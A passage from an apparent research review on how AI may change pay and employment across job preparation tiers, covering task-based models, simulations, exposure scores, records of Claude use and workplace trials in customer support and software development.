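Firms also have more incentive to automate jobs with few tasks. If a system that costs $10 million to install automates one of a worker's twenty tasks, the firm still needs someone for the other nineteen, but if it automates the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. aleximas concludes that jobs built around one or two core tasks, such as long-haul trucking and warehouse work, are in more danger than their exposure scores suggest, whereas a management consultant's job combines at least seven or eight distinct tasks. A reader's comment under the essay adds that as AI takes over one task after another, a job like the consultant's gradually becomes a job with few tasks, and firms may then replace the worker quite suddenly.

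All of this assumes that the remaining tasks stay with the same person. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes weak bundles, whose tasks have little to do with each other, from strong bundles, whose tasks depend on each other. AI can take over one task in a weak bundle and leave a narrower job, while a job made of a strong bundle stays whole. A doctor who no longer types notes can use the time to examine patients, but a translator at an agency that gives the drafting to AI may receive fewer paid hours of editing.

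### Do high-preparation jobs have more protected tasks?

Nearly all jobs combine different kinds of tasks, including most low-preparation jobs. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, group about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories and estimate how workers divide their time among them. A single category takes up more than half of working time in only 2% of occupations. Task variety alone therefore does not separate the tiers, although the claim that AI augments high-preparation occupations often rests on the idea that they contain more tasks AI cannot do.

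The BIS simulation comes closer to a direct test. Auer and colleagues divide the skills used in each of 711 American occupations into core and side skills. Bookkeeping, for example, is the core skill of a bookkeeper but a side skill for a doctor. They then assume that AI masters cognitive skills in order of their O\*NET difficulty ratings, and calculate which skills it can master at three levels of capability.

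At the lowest level, AI reaches about 12% of side skills on average and almost no core skills, so it helps everyone. At the middle level, it reaches 27% of side skills but only 5% of core skills in the best-paid quarter of occupations, while in low-wage jobs it reaches both about equally. At the highest level, it reaches about 25% of both kinds in the lowest-paid quarter, compared with 62% of side skills and 20% of core skills in the best-paid quarter. Auer and colleagues conclude that AI will tend to complement well-paid workers and replace badly paid ones, even though well-paid workers are more exposed overall.

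This supports the claim, with two reservations. First, the result depends heavily on the assumption that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. If AI can draft a legal argument before it can deal with an unusual complaint, the core skills of well-paid jobs are less safe than the simulation implies. Second, even if the assumption holds, the protection is temporary. Between the middle and highest levels of AI capability, exposure of core skills in the best-paid quarter rises from 5% to 20%, and Auer and colleagues accept that an extremely capable AI would endanger all cognitive workers. AI has become much better at difficult cognitive work since they published in 2024.

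The other limitation is that the simulation covers only skills used with a computer. Dishwashers and home carers do most of their work away from one. Once physical tasks are counted, low-tier workers also have work protected from AI that they can move into, though it is a kind that pays less.

Schmidt and colleagues include manual tasks in their projection for AI. They assume that AI can take over cognitive tasks fully if they take less than a year to learn, and by half if they take one to five years. Under these assumptions, roughly a third of all tasks have some exposure. Even after accounting for concentration, the model projects that demand for high-education occupations will fall by 0.65% a year relative to low-education ones, or about 6% over a decade, because any protection educated workers get from their unexposed tasks is too small to offset their higher exposure. Occupations with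 average education requirements do worst of all, likely because much clerical work is neither physical nor especially hard to learn. Relative to middle-wage occupations, demand falls by 0.85% a year for clerical and technical jobs, but by only 0.29% for sales and professional ones.

Whether AI raises or cuts pay in a tier depends on which tasks are hard for AI. Difficult cognitive tasks are more common in high-preparation jobs, and physical tasks are more common in low-preparation jobs. Office jobs in between have fewer of either. When Schmidt and colleagues replace their own assumption with the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, the projected decline for sales and professional occupations rises to 0.82% a year.

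### Expert and inexpert tasks

Concentration concerns how many tasks AI takes over, but Autor and Thompson argue that it also matters which tasks those are. They compare American accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who did similar routine work around 1980 and lost much of it to computers. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled statements, while inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and worked out prices. Over the following four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%.

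Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, the easy part of the accounting clerk's job, and left complex reconciliation and problem-solving. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, which had once required training. The remaining tasks were mostly counting and stocking shelves, which almost anyone could do, so more people entered inventory work and its pay fell.

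Autor and Thompson summarise the prediction for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

| | AI takes the expert tasks | AI takes the inexpert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise the job requires | Falls | Rises |
| Employment | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Wages | Flat or fall | Rise |

Pay and employment move in opposite directions because automation changes the supply of qualified workers. In the worked example, AI changed demand instead, which tends to move pay and employment in the same direction. Supply and demand can change at the same time. Autor and Thompson find that occupations that lost tasks tended to lose jobs and pay, and that a change in expertise had a separate, additional effect.

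In their formal model, automation can first raise and then lower pay in the same occupation. Every job contains some generic tasks that anyone can do and some that require a certain level of expertise. A worker who lacks the expertise for any one required task produces nothing. Automation starts with the tasks that require the least expertise and works upwards. As long as machines cannot do some of an occupation's tasks, its workers earn more, because they have better equipment and less expert workers still cannot compete with them. Once machines can do the most expert task, less expert workers enter the occupation and wages fall. In this model, AI that gradually progressed from easy to difficult work would first reduce pay in the low tier while raising it in the high tier, and then reduce it in the high tier too.

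Three assumptions shape the model's result. Demand for each occupation's output is elastic, so higher productivity never saturates the market. The supply of capital is fixed, because otherwise all the benefits of automation would eventually go to workers. And machines take over the least expert tasks first, which has not always happened. Autor and Thompson mention that factories destroyed the skilled trade of handloom weaving soon after 1815 while leaving simple, gruelling work for people.

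To test the theory, they score the expertise each task requires by the rarity of the words in its description. "Makes beds" scores low, and reinstalling plumbing and electrical connections scores high. Across 303 occupations, jobs that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 15% more in 1980 and about 19% more in 2018, after adjusting for workers' education and broad type of occupation. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation between those years, its wages rose by 18%.

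Expertise in this sense therefore varies among occupations with similar schooling, and the effect of AI can too. But the measure has a weakness in the high tier, where managerial and executive jobs with higher scores paid slightly less, if anything. A manager who has to "make decisions" may need rare judgement that the measure misses because the words are common.

Proofreaders and taxi drivers also fit the pattern. Spelling checkers took over the easier part of proofreaders' work. By 2018 there were 60% fewer proofreaders than in 1980, but their hourly pay had risen by 44%, compared with 20% in other occupations. Satellite navigation meant that taxi drivers and chauffeurs no longer had to memorise a city's streets. Their employment rose by 249% over the same period, mostly after 2000, and their pay grew more slowly than average. But ride-hailing companies also let people drive without a traditional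 taxi licence, so the reduced need for expertise is not the only explanation for the influx.

Autor and Thompson find that routine tasks were often the most expert part of basic clerical and assembly-line jobs. In professional and technical jobs, routine tasks were mostly supporting work such as data entry, filing and standard reports. Software that took over these tasks therefore lowered required expertise and pay in the first group and raised both in the second. People usually have this pattern in mind when they say that technology augments high-preparation jobs. But employment rose in the first group and fell in the second, so fewer people held the high-preparation jobs whose pay had risen.

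AI can attempt expert tasks, such as a lawyer's research or a programmer's code, as well as routine ones, such as their filing. If it takes over the expert part of these jobs, employment in them would rise and pay would fall, as happened with inventory clerks. The effect also depends on who does the task. Proofreading is inexpert work for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant, so a proofreading tool can help the professor and hurt the assistant.

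### What the estimated models project

Several research teams have quantified these mechanisms with simulations, so their results are projections rather than observations. They estimate how productive different workers are at different tasks, make assumptions about what AI can do, and allow the simulated workers to change occupation.

Freund and Mann ask what happens when AI takes over processing and analysing records, the task category most exposed to AI in their data. Average pay rises in the occupations that did most of this work, such as financial clerks, but the workers initially in those occupations lose on average. Those who chose the job because they were good with records leave for other work and take a pay cut. Those who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating colleagues stay, spend more time on what they do well, and earn more. The largest gains go to newcomers previously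 kept out because they were weak at handling records.

The size of these movements is uncertain because the simulated workers change occupations too easily. Only 18% stay in their occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the survey data. This version of the model also holds the price of each occupation's output constant, which rules out the demand effect in the worked example.

In a later version of the paper, Freund and Mann (2026) let prices and wages adjust throughout the economy. Low earners now gain more than high earners. Workers with moderate exposure to AI benefit on average, while those with high exposure lose. The return to social skills rises and the return to analytical skills falls. Since analytical skills are a large part of what graduates offer employers, this would narrow the pay gap between the tiers. However, the researchers sort people by earnings rather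 than job zone.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, reach a similar result and attribute it to simplification, a third way AI changes tasks besides augmentation and automation, in which AI reduces the skill needed to do a task well. An earlier version of their paper gives the example of AI that makes a radiologist's reports easier to write. Augmentation in their sense makes everyone more productive, whereas simplification helps the less skilled most, because it lets competent beginners do tasks that used to require an expert, while experts gain very little.

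In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28% and the 90-10 ratio falls by 24%. This ratio is the wage of someone who earns more than 90% of workers divided by the wage of someone who earns more than only 10%. If those wages were $120,000 and $30,000, the ratio would fall from 4 to about 3. Almost all of this narrowing comes from simplification, while automation and augmentation produce most of the rise in average wages. The earlier version, Althoff and Reichardt (2025), projected gains of more than 40% for the bottom half of the wage distribution and close to zero at the top.

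Simplification also changes which occupations grow. Employment in administrative occupations falls sharply, and construction and manufacturing become more important. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most, as in Autor and Thompson's theory. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. Law, political science and philosophy lose value as university subjects, while engineering gains.

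These figures assume that everyone adopts AI. In practice, less skilled workers have adopted it more slowly, so Althoff and Reichardt also estimate the model with adoption costs that are highest for these workers. The 90-10 ratio then falls by 15%, and average wages rise by only 0.3%. Because the average barely rises, some workers must lose pay for the ratio to fall this much.

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) examines how far workers can escape a fall in demand by changing occupation. Automation by robots and conventional software is concentrated in manual occupations, and AI in cognitive ones, so an office worker whose job loses value will find that jobs requiring similar skills have lost value too. Fan estimates that about 40% of a relative change in labour demand ends up in wages, and that workers recover only about 20% of their wage losses by changing occupation.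 If demand for an occupation fell by 10% relative to others, its relative pay would fall by about 4%, and its workers would recover about 0.8 percentage points of that by switching.

Rapid adoption of AI makes this worse. If AI reaches the scale of earlier automation by 2030, Fan estimates that movement between occupations would initially absorb less than a third of the shift in demand. Because Fan places AI's effects in cognitively demanding jobs, the workers with few other occupations to move to would mostly be in the middle and high tiers. But the estimate only covers how the labour market absorbs a shock. Fan assumes that AI replaces labour in the tasks it can do, and does not examine whether AI might increase demand for the same workers.

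In three of the models (Freund and Mann's, Althoff and Reichardt's, and that of Schmidt and colleagues), AI favours lower earners or less educated occupations, while in the BIS simulation it favours the well-paid. Counting this as three to one overstates the case, because Freund and Mann and Althoff and Reichardt estimate workers' skills from the same American survey, which has followed one generation since 1979, and all three models rely on judgements, mostly by language models, of which tasks AI can do or how long they take to learn. The main disagreement is about what AI does to difficult cognitive work. In the BIS simulation, AI cannot do such work until late, so it continues to protect the people who do it, whereas in Althoff and Reichardt's model AI lets other people do it.

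### When the high tier gains and when it loses

A simple supply-and-demand calculation combines the mechanisms. Let *D* be the percentage change in the number of workers employers want at the old wage, and *S* the percentage change in the number of qualified people willing to work at that wage. *D* depends on displacement, the demand effect and new tasks. *S* depends on whether AI raises or lowers the expertise required, and on whether workers arrive from other occupations. Suppose a 1% rise in pay makes employers want 1% fewer workers and attracts 1% more. For small changes, pay then changes by (*D* − *S*)/2 and employment by (*D* + *S*)/2. The table shows two invented cases.

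| Case | Tier | *D* | *S* | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tier gains | High | +10% | −2% | +6% | +4% |
| | Low | −8% | +4% | −6% | −2% |
| Low tier gains | High | −4% | +8% | −6% | +2% |
| | Low | +6% | −4% | +5% | +1% |

In the first case, AI takes over the side tasks of high-preparation jobs and the core tasks of low-preparation ones. Lawyers, for example, get help with billing and filing, so their services become cheaper and clients buy many more of them. Fewer people qualify for the work that remains, because it is harder. In customer service, a low-preparation job, AI answers most queries, and customers do not ask many more questions even though answering them costs less. The remaining work needs less training, so more people can apply for fewer jobs. Pay rises in the high tier and falls in the low tier only if hard cognitive work remains hard even with AI, and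 if lower prices raise demand for the high tier's output enough to outweigh the labour saved. New tasks would strengthen this effect if most of them required long preparation.

In the second case, AI takes over or simplifies expert cognitive work. Employers want somewhat fewer people in high-preparation jobs at the old wage, while many more people can now do those jobs, so pay falls. Some of these people come from the low tier, which leaves fewer workers there. A care home that loses staff to newly accessible office jobs has to pay its remaining staff more. Demand for physical and personal services also rises, because AI cannot yet supply them and people spend on them part of what they save on other things. Employment in the high tier still grows slightly in this case, so a study that measured only employment would miss the fall in pay.

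Occupational licences could block the second outcome. Someone with a good AI system might be able to draft a contract, but in most places only a qualified lawyer may represent a client in court. Where the law reserves work for people with a degree, simplification cannot increase *S* by much, and the gains stay with those already licensed or go to clients. Many Zone 5 occupations have this protection, but many Zone 4 occupations, such as programming and marketing, do not. AI could therefore widen the pay gap between licensed and unlicensed occupations in the high tier, while narrowing the gap between the unlicensed ones and the low tier.

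## Exposure scores and usage records by job zone

Each of these projections starts from a judgement about which tasks AI can do. Exposure scores are such judgements expressed as a number for every occupation, so they indicate which job zones AI could affect. Records of what people ask chatbots to do show roughly which zones AI is already used in.

### How a score is built

Many later exposure scores copy or adapt the rubric in *GPTs are GPTs*. The rubric gives a task 1 if a general-purpose AI system alone could halve the time the task takes, 0.5 if the system would also need extra software, access to company data or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, which some researchers weight by working time.

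The table applies the rubric to a customer service representative with only three tasks. The ratings and time shares are invented.

| Task | Rating | Share of time | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to customers by telephone | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Keeping records of complaints | 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Calculating charges in the billing system | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Whole occupation | | 100% | 0.40 |

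If the three tasks counted equally, the score would be 0.50. The billing task's value of 0.5 is also only a convention. The time-weighted score would fall to 0.30 if gains that depend on extra software got no credit, and rise to 0.50 if they got full credit. None of these figures measures the share of the job that AI will take over.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* uses a more detailed method. For each task, a language model plays a worker being interviewed by a labour economist. The simulated worker divides the task into steps and estimates how long each one takes. It then looks at a chatbot's answer to a realistic request and estimates how much time that answer would save on each step. One simulated computer programmer estimated that the chatbot would save 25 minutes of the hour it takes to draw a workflow diagram, and eight of the 25 minutes it takes to go over the design with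 colleagues. The researchers run each simulation three times and use the median saving.

The simulation is closer to a test than a rating is, because a chatbot has to answer an actual request. But nobody times a real worker or checks finished work, so the score still depends on how well a language model represents the job. The simulation's main advantage is that its steps show what limits the time saving. For restaurant hosts who take reservations, a rating-based method estimated a saving of 80–100%, and the simulation estimated 0–25%. A chatbot with no connection to the booking system can do little to update a waiting list.

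### Exposure rises up to Zone 4

In 2023, *GPTs are GPTs* found that exposure rose with preparation from Zone 1 to Zone 4, then levelled off or fell slightly in Zone 5. Its ratings assumed the AI systems of that year. In 2026, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* found the same pattern both with the simulations and with a rating rubric updated for newer models.

The two methods agree much less about the amount of exposure. In the simulations, 46.6% of occupations have at least half of their tasks in the exposed group, where a chatbot would save at least a quarter of the time. Under the rubric, the figure is 68.7%. Both methods cover only chatbots, not agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

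Exposure rises with preparation largely because language models work with text. Occupations where writing or reading comprehension is more important have a larger share of tasks that the simulations count as exposed, with a correlation of 0.75 for each skill. Physical work is the most common obstacle to saving time, and it makes up most of many Zone 1-2 jobs, such as dishwashing and farm work. Of the obstacles that better technology or different arrangements could remove, the main ones are privacy rules and companies' own software systems.

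Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, scored American occupations for unpleasant conditions such as hazards, outdoor work, repetitive motion and lack of discretion. Within broad occupational groups, occupations one standard deviation more exposed to language models scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on these conditions. Once Yu accounted for physical demands such as climbing and standing, the difference fell to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The low exposure of unpleasant jobs therefore mostly reflects how physical they are. About 41 million jobs were in occupations with worse-than-median conditions and below-median exposure, including construction labourers, nursing assistants and restaurant cooks.

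Exposure probably stops rising in Zone 5 because the zone combines very different professions. Lawyers work mainly with documents, while surgeons and dentists work with their hands. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, found a similar split in the use of agents. They collected about 888,000 files of instructions for AI agents from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and measured how closely the wording matched O\*NET's task descriptions. Computer programmers had the highest score, 0.19, and oral surgeons the lowest, 0.04.

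Lee and colleagues then grouped occupations by the education they typically require, instead of by job zone, and compared those with the same 2023 exposure rating. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree, one that pays twice as much as another scores about 0.025 higher. The higher-paying occupation also scores about 0.016 higher among those that require a high school diploma or less, but about 0.013 lower among those that require a master's degree or more.

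They suggest that the work of the best-paid professionals may be hard to specify in advance, or that these professionals can choose how quickly to turn their work into written procedures. Another possible explanation is that few surgeons post files on GitHub. Most people who do are technically skilled early adopters, and a close match in wording does not show that anyone in the occupation uses the agent.

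### Older measures pointed the other way

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compares seven exposure measures. In those published since 2020, exposure rises with pay. Older measures, such as the one Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published in 2017, support the idea that machines mainly threaten low-preparation jobs. Theirs gives high scores to occupations that require little creativity, social skill or dexterity, and its scores fall steeply as pay rises. But a 2018 measure, which treated high-stakes tasks as unsuitable for machine learning, has no relationship with pay.

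Lee and colleagues checked whether people have built the most AI agents for the occupations that Frey and Osborne considered most at risk. The two lists overlap about as much as they would by chance. Someone who assumes that AI exposure is highest in low-preparation occupations may therefore be relying on a forecast made before language models could write.

The mix of pay and exposure also differs by zone. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* averages five of the newer measures and finds the highest exposure in Zone 4, where most jobs require a bachelor's degree. Most jobs in computing, finance, engineering and law have above-median pay and above-median exposure. Well-paid jobs with low exposure, such as plumber, carpenter and dental hygienist, are most common in Zone 3.

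Office and administrative work is also highly exposed but pays less than those professional fields. Some of these jobs, such as customer service, require little preparation. The study considers below-median pay with above-median exposure the most vulnerable combination. The low average exposure of Zone 1-2 is therefore a poor guide to the prospects of its office workers.

### How measurement choices change who counts as exposed

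Estimates of how many workers AI could affect depend heavily on the value given to tasks that need extra software. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the estimates with different values. They compared the 2023 ratings with new ones from seven language models, based on recent news and research about each task. In another version, they adjusted the new ratings to fit records of the tasks people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system, for. The table shows the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

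| Credit for tasks that need extra software or image recognition | 2023 ratings | New ratings | New ratings fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 ratings, the number of exposed workers ranges from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, depending on how much credit tasks in the middle category receive, although the underlying judgements about each task are the same. The number varies less with the new ratings because the models placed far fewer tasks in that category. The credit also determines whether the new ratings imply more or less exposure than the 2023 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the right amount of credit cannot be settled with data, because it depends on whether the score should describe what AI can do today or what it could do once companies have connected it to their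 systems.

Some occupations' exposure scores changed a great deal in the version fitted to Claude use. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. A study using the older scores would have counted court reporters among the most exposed workers in the country.

The difference in exposure between low-paid and high-paid workers is more stable. Mouchel and colleagues report this difference by pay rather than by job zone. Under the 2023 ratings, average exposure is 0.18 for the lowest-paid fifth of workers and 0.50 for the highest-paid fifth. In the version fitted to Claude use, the averages are 0.09 and 0.42. The highest-paid fifth is at least 2.8 times as exposed as the lowest-paid fifth in every version they tested with half credit.

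A programme that helped only workers in occupations with exposure scores above 0.5 would reach different people depending on which version of the scores it used. In the lowest-paid fifth, 4.7% would qualify under the 2023 ratings but only 0.5% under the fitted version. Part of this difference arises because many Claude users do well-paid office work. Fitting the scores to their behaviour lowers the scores of occupations with few Claude users, even if AI could be useful there.

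### What people use Claude for

Exposure scores describe what AI could do, so researchers also look at what people ask it to do. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic matched one million conversations with Claude from December 2024 and January 2025 to O\*NET tasks. Because O\*NET has nearly 20,000 distinct task descriptions, too many to compare with every conversation, they arranged the tasks in a tree, from broad categories down to single tasks, and had Claude choose a branch at each level until it reached the closest match. To protect users' privacy, they counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

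Use of Claude rose with preparation from Zone 1 to Zone 4 and was lower in Zone 5, as the exposure scores were. It was highest in the upper quarter of the pay scale, though not at the very top. Much of this reflects software work. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 37.2% of use, and most of the high-use occupations in the upper quarter of pay were in software. The peak in Zone 4 is therefore not evidence that bachelor's-level jobs in general made heavy use of Claude.

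In most occupations, AI use was also limited to a small share of tasks. About 36% of occupations had some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% had it in three quarters or more. For physical therapists, for example, the records included use for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment.

The method matches conversations to job tasks without identifying the user, so a conversation about nutrition is assigned to dietitians whether it comes from a dietitian or from someone planning dinner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites later Anthropic figures in which coursework accounts for about one conversation in eight. These conversations probably make teachers appear to use AI more than they do, since a student who asks for an explanation gets the same help a tutor would give. The data also excluded business customers. Both problems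 could distort the comparison between job zones, because members of the public are more likely to ask Claude for legal or medical help than for help with dishwashing.

AI could also help with tasks for which it is rarely used. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* compared its simulations with Claude records and found little or no use for 79% of the tasks on which a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time. One of these tasks is administering construction contracts as an architect, where a chatbot could summarise clauses and write up meetings. Lawyers may also use specialised legal software, which does not appear in Claude's records.

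### How conversations become automation or augmentation

Anthropic's researchers also have Claude label each conversation by how the user worked with it. They use five labels and combine them into automation and augmentation:

- **Directive** (automation): the user hands over a task and Claude completes it
- **Feedback loop** (automation): Claude does the task with small corrections from the user, such as error messages
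- **Task iteration** (augmentation): the user and Claude refine a piece of work together
- **Learning** (augmentation): the user asks for an explanation
- **Validation** (augmentation): the user asks Claude to check or improve existing work

Handa and colleagues classified 57% of the use in their data as augmentation and 43% as automation. These labels describe the conversation, not what happened afterwards, so they are an imperfect guide to whether AI replaces workers. For example, if a company stops hiring copywriters because its marketing manager now refines advertisements with Claude, those conversations count as augmentation.

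The share of automation is higher in later figures that include business use. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, automation made up about 40% of queries in the ordinary chat service in August 2025, close to the earlier figure, but about 70% of queries sent through Anthropic's programming interface, which companies mainly use to build Claude into their own software. The two sources contributed almost equal numbers of queries, so automation made up roughly 55% of the total. In the 2026 figures that Fan cites, directive use was the most common of the five types of use, at 32.6% of conversations. Claude became markedly better at writing software on its own in early 2026, after the August data were collected, so the current share of automation may well be higher.

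### Observed exposure

Observed exposure combines an exposure score with records of use. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic created the best-known version in 2026 to look for effects on unemployment and hiring. As Mouchel and colleagues explain, a task gets a score above zero only if it meets two conditions. It must appear at least 100 times in the records of work-related use, about 0.0025% of the total, and its 2023 exposure rating must be at least 0.5. Its score is then:

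task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of use that is automation

A task scores 0.5 if people use AI only to augment their work on it, and 1 if they use AI only to automate it. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time spent on each.

Suppose that people often use Claude to record complaints, and that 60% of this use is automation. The task then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Calculating charges appears only 40 times, so it scores 0. Talking by telephone also scores 0, because its 2023 rating was 0. Recording complaints takes 30% of the representative's time, so the occupation's observed exposure is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, compared with an ordinary exposure score of 0.40. If calculating charges later passed 100 uses, half of them automation, the occupation's observed exposure would rise to 0.39.

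Most scores are low. Across the occupations in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, the average is 0.08 and the highest is 0.73. Lee and colleagues report a median that rounds to zero. The measure helps identify occupations in which people already use AI for much of the work, but it cannot distinguish between the many occupations at or near zero.

Observed exposure also depends on the 2023 ratings it is often meant to improve on. If the raters thought that AI could not help with a task, the task's score stays at zero however often people now use Claude for it. So if voice systems started to take many of the representative's telephone calls, the occupation's observed exposure would not change. The formula also gives automation up to twice the weight of augmentation, which builds in the assumption that automation matters more to workers. If workers in occupations with high observed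 exposure were found to do worse, that would support the assumption only if the amount of use alone could not explain the result.

### Automation-type use and lower job zones

If AI automates low-preparation jobs and augments high-preparation ones, the balance between the two kinds of use should differ between job zones. Mullens and Shen (2025), in *2ACT*, looked for this difference in 545 occupations. For each occupation, they averaged the task labels that Handa and colleagues had published, giving important tasks more weight. They then added O\*NET's ratings of the knowledge, skills and abilities each occupation requires, and estimated how well the averages and ratings together predict its job zone.

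| Type of use | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive (automation) | −2.58 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Feedback loop (automation) | −15.23 | 6.19 | 0.01 |
| Task iteration (augmentation) | +2.19 | 1.15 | 0.06 |

A negative coefficient means that occupations with more of this type of use tend to be in lower zones. For an occupation with average skill requirements, a directive share 10 percentage points higher is associated with about 23% lower odds of being in a higher zone. The same difference in task iteration is associated with about 24% higher odds. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong by chance if none existed. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the automation result is significant. Mullens and Shen give no separate coefficients for learning or validation, so their support for the augmentation half of the claim comes mainly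 from task iteration. They also report a positive coefficient for extended thinking, which they interpret as deeper engagement by the user, but it is not significant either (p = 0.09).

Directive use is more closely associated with higher job zones in occupations that need a lot of engineering and physical science knowledge than in other occupations. An engineer who hands routine calculations to Claude is automating them, but may keep the most valuable part of the job. Task iteration is most closely associated with higher zones in occupations that require strong analytical skills.

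Mullens and Shen say that adding the AI measures raised the model's fit from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their other statistics do not support this. The fit is calculated from the log-likelihood, which improved only from −408.68 to −401.29. That implies a rise from 0.48 to about 0.49. The published figures also imply that both models estimated 19 parameters, which is impossible if one model has all the other's predictors plus more. AI use may therefore add much less information about an occupation's job zone than the study suggests.

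Even without these problems, the study could not show that AI moves occupations or workers between zones. O\*NET assigns zones mainly by the education a job requires, and it assigned most of them before anyone could use Claude. A lawyer's job, for example, is in Zone 5 because it requires a law degree. It is more likely that the nature of the work determines both the preparation it needs and how people use AI for it. Mullens and Shen describe some combinations of skills and AI use as "skill bridges" to better jobs, but they did not follow any workers from one job to another.

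Pay shows a similar association. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* ranked 872 occupations by their share of Claude's augmentation use and, separately, by their share of its automation use. It divided each ranking into ten equal groups and compared average salaries. Near the top of the rankings, the augmentation groups were better paid than the matching automation groups, by as much as $7,000 a year in the second-highest group.

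The AI use in the study cannot have caused this difference, because the salaries date from 2022 and the conversations from August 2025. The difference may arise because well-paid work is harder to hand over completely to AI. It also depends on relatively few tasks, since most had similar amounts of automation and augmentation. The tasks with far more augmentation mainly involved teaching, counselling and scholarly writing. The records also did not separate work from personal use, so part of the difference may come from students and other people outside the occupation.

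### Why exposure alone cannot explain losses in the low tier

High-preparation occupations are more exposed to AI than low-preparation ones, and people use Claude more for their tasks. But the job and pay losses that Marguerit found were in low-skilled occupations, so something other than average exposure must explain why they were concentrated there.

If a tier with low average exposure loses more jobs than one with high average exposure, differences within the low-exposure tier could be part of the reason. Suppose the low tier has 8 million physical jobs with an exposure of 0.05 and 2 million office jobs with an exposure of 0.60, while the high tier has 10 million jobs that all have an exposure of 0.50. Average exposure in the low tier is 0.16. If AI eliminates a tenth of the low-tier office jobs and no high-tier jobs, the low tier loses 200,000 jobs despite its lower average exposure.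 A comparison of tier averages would miss that all the losses were in highly exposed jobs.

This doesn't explain why employers would cut low-tier office jobs but keep equally exposed high-tier jobs. They may automate the former and augment the latter, as the claim holds. Lee and colleagues provide a little evidence for this. Among occupations with the same pay and 2023 exposure rating, those that require no more than a high school diploma scored 0.008 higher on the study's measure of agent use than those that require a bachelor's degree. But the difference is small on a scale that runs from 0.04 to 0.19, and it concerns instructions people have written for agents, not jobs that employers have cut.

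The difference could also come from customer demand, if lower prices raise demand for legal advice more than for answers to billing queries. One occupation could then shrink while another with the same exposure score and the same mix of automation and augmentation grew.

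## Experiments: who gains most within an occupation

Workplace trials measure how much more a worker gets done with AI, which exposure scores and usage records do not. Researchers give an AI tool to some workers and compare their output with that of colleagues doing the same job without it. Very few trials compare people with different levels of preparation.

### Customer support

Customer service representatives are in Zone 1-2. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a large business software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. The weakest fifth, judged by their earlier speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, resolved 36% more. The strongest fifth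 showed no significant change in output, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

Managers decided who received the assistant first, so this was not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output with the change among agents who did not yet have the assistant. A small pilot, in which the company gave the assistant to about half of some 50 workers at random, produced similar results.

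This pattern probably arose because the assistant was trained on past chats, including those of the best agents. It passed their methods on to beginners but helped the best agents little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Agents stayed more productive than before even when the assistant was down, so some of the gain came from learning.

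Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised trial with 5,940 first-year customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. Over four weeks, access to an AI assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the weakest fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 points for the strongest fifth. With the assistant, the strongest agents seem to have turned more of their attention to other chats, which left customers waiting longer for replies.

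The estimated effects for the top and bottom fifths may be too large. Weighting the five groups equally gives an average effect of around 0.15 points, more than three times the overall effect. One possible explanation is that an agent with only a few ratings can easily land in either group by chance and then move back towards the average, with or without AI.

### Software development

Software developers are in Zone 4. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The tool was an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as the developer typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about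 6% to 46%.

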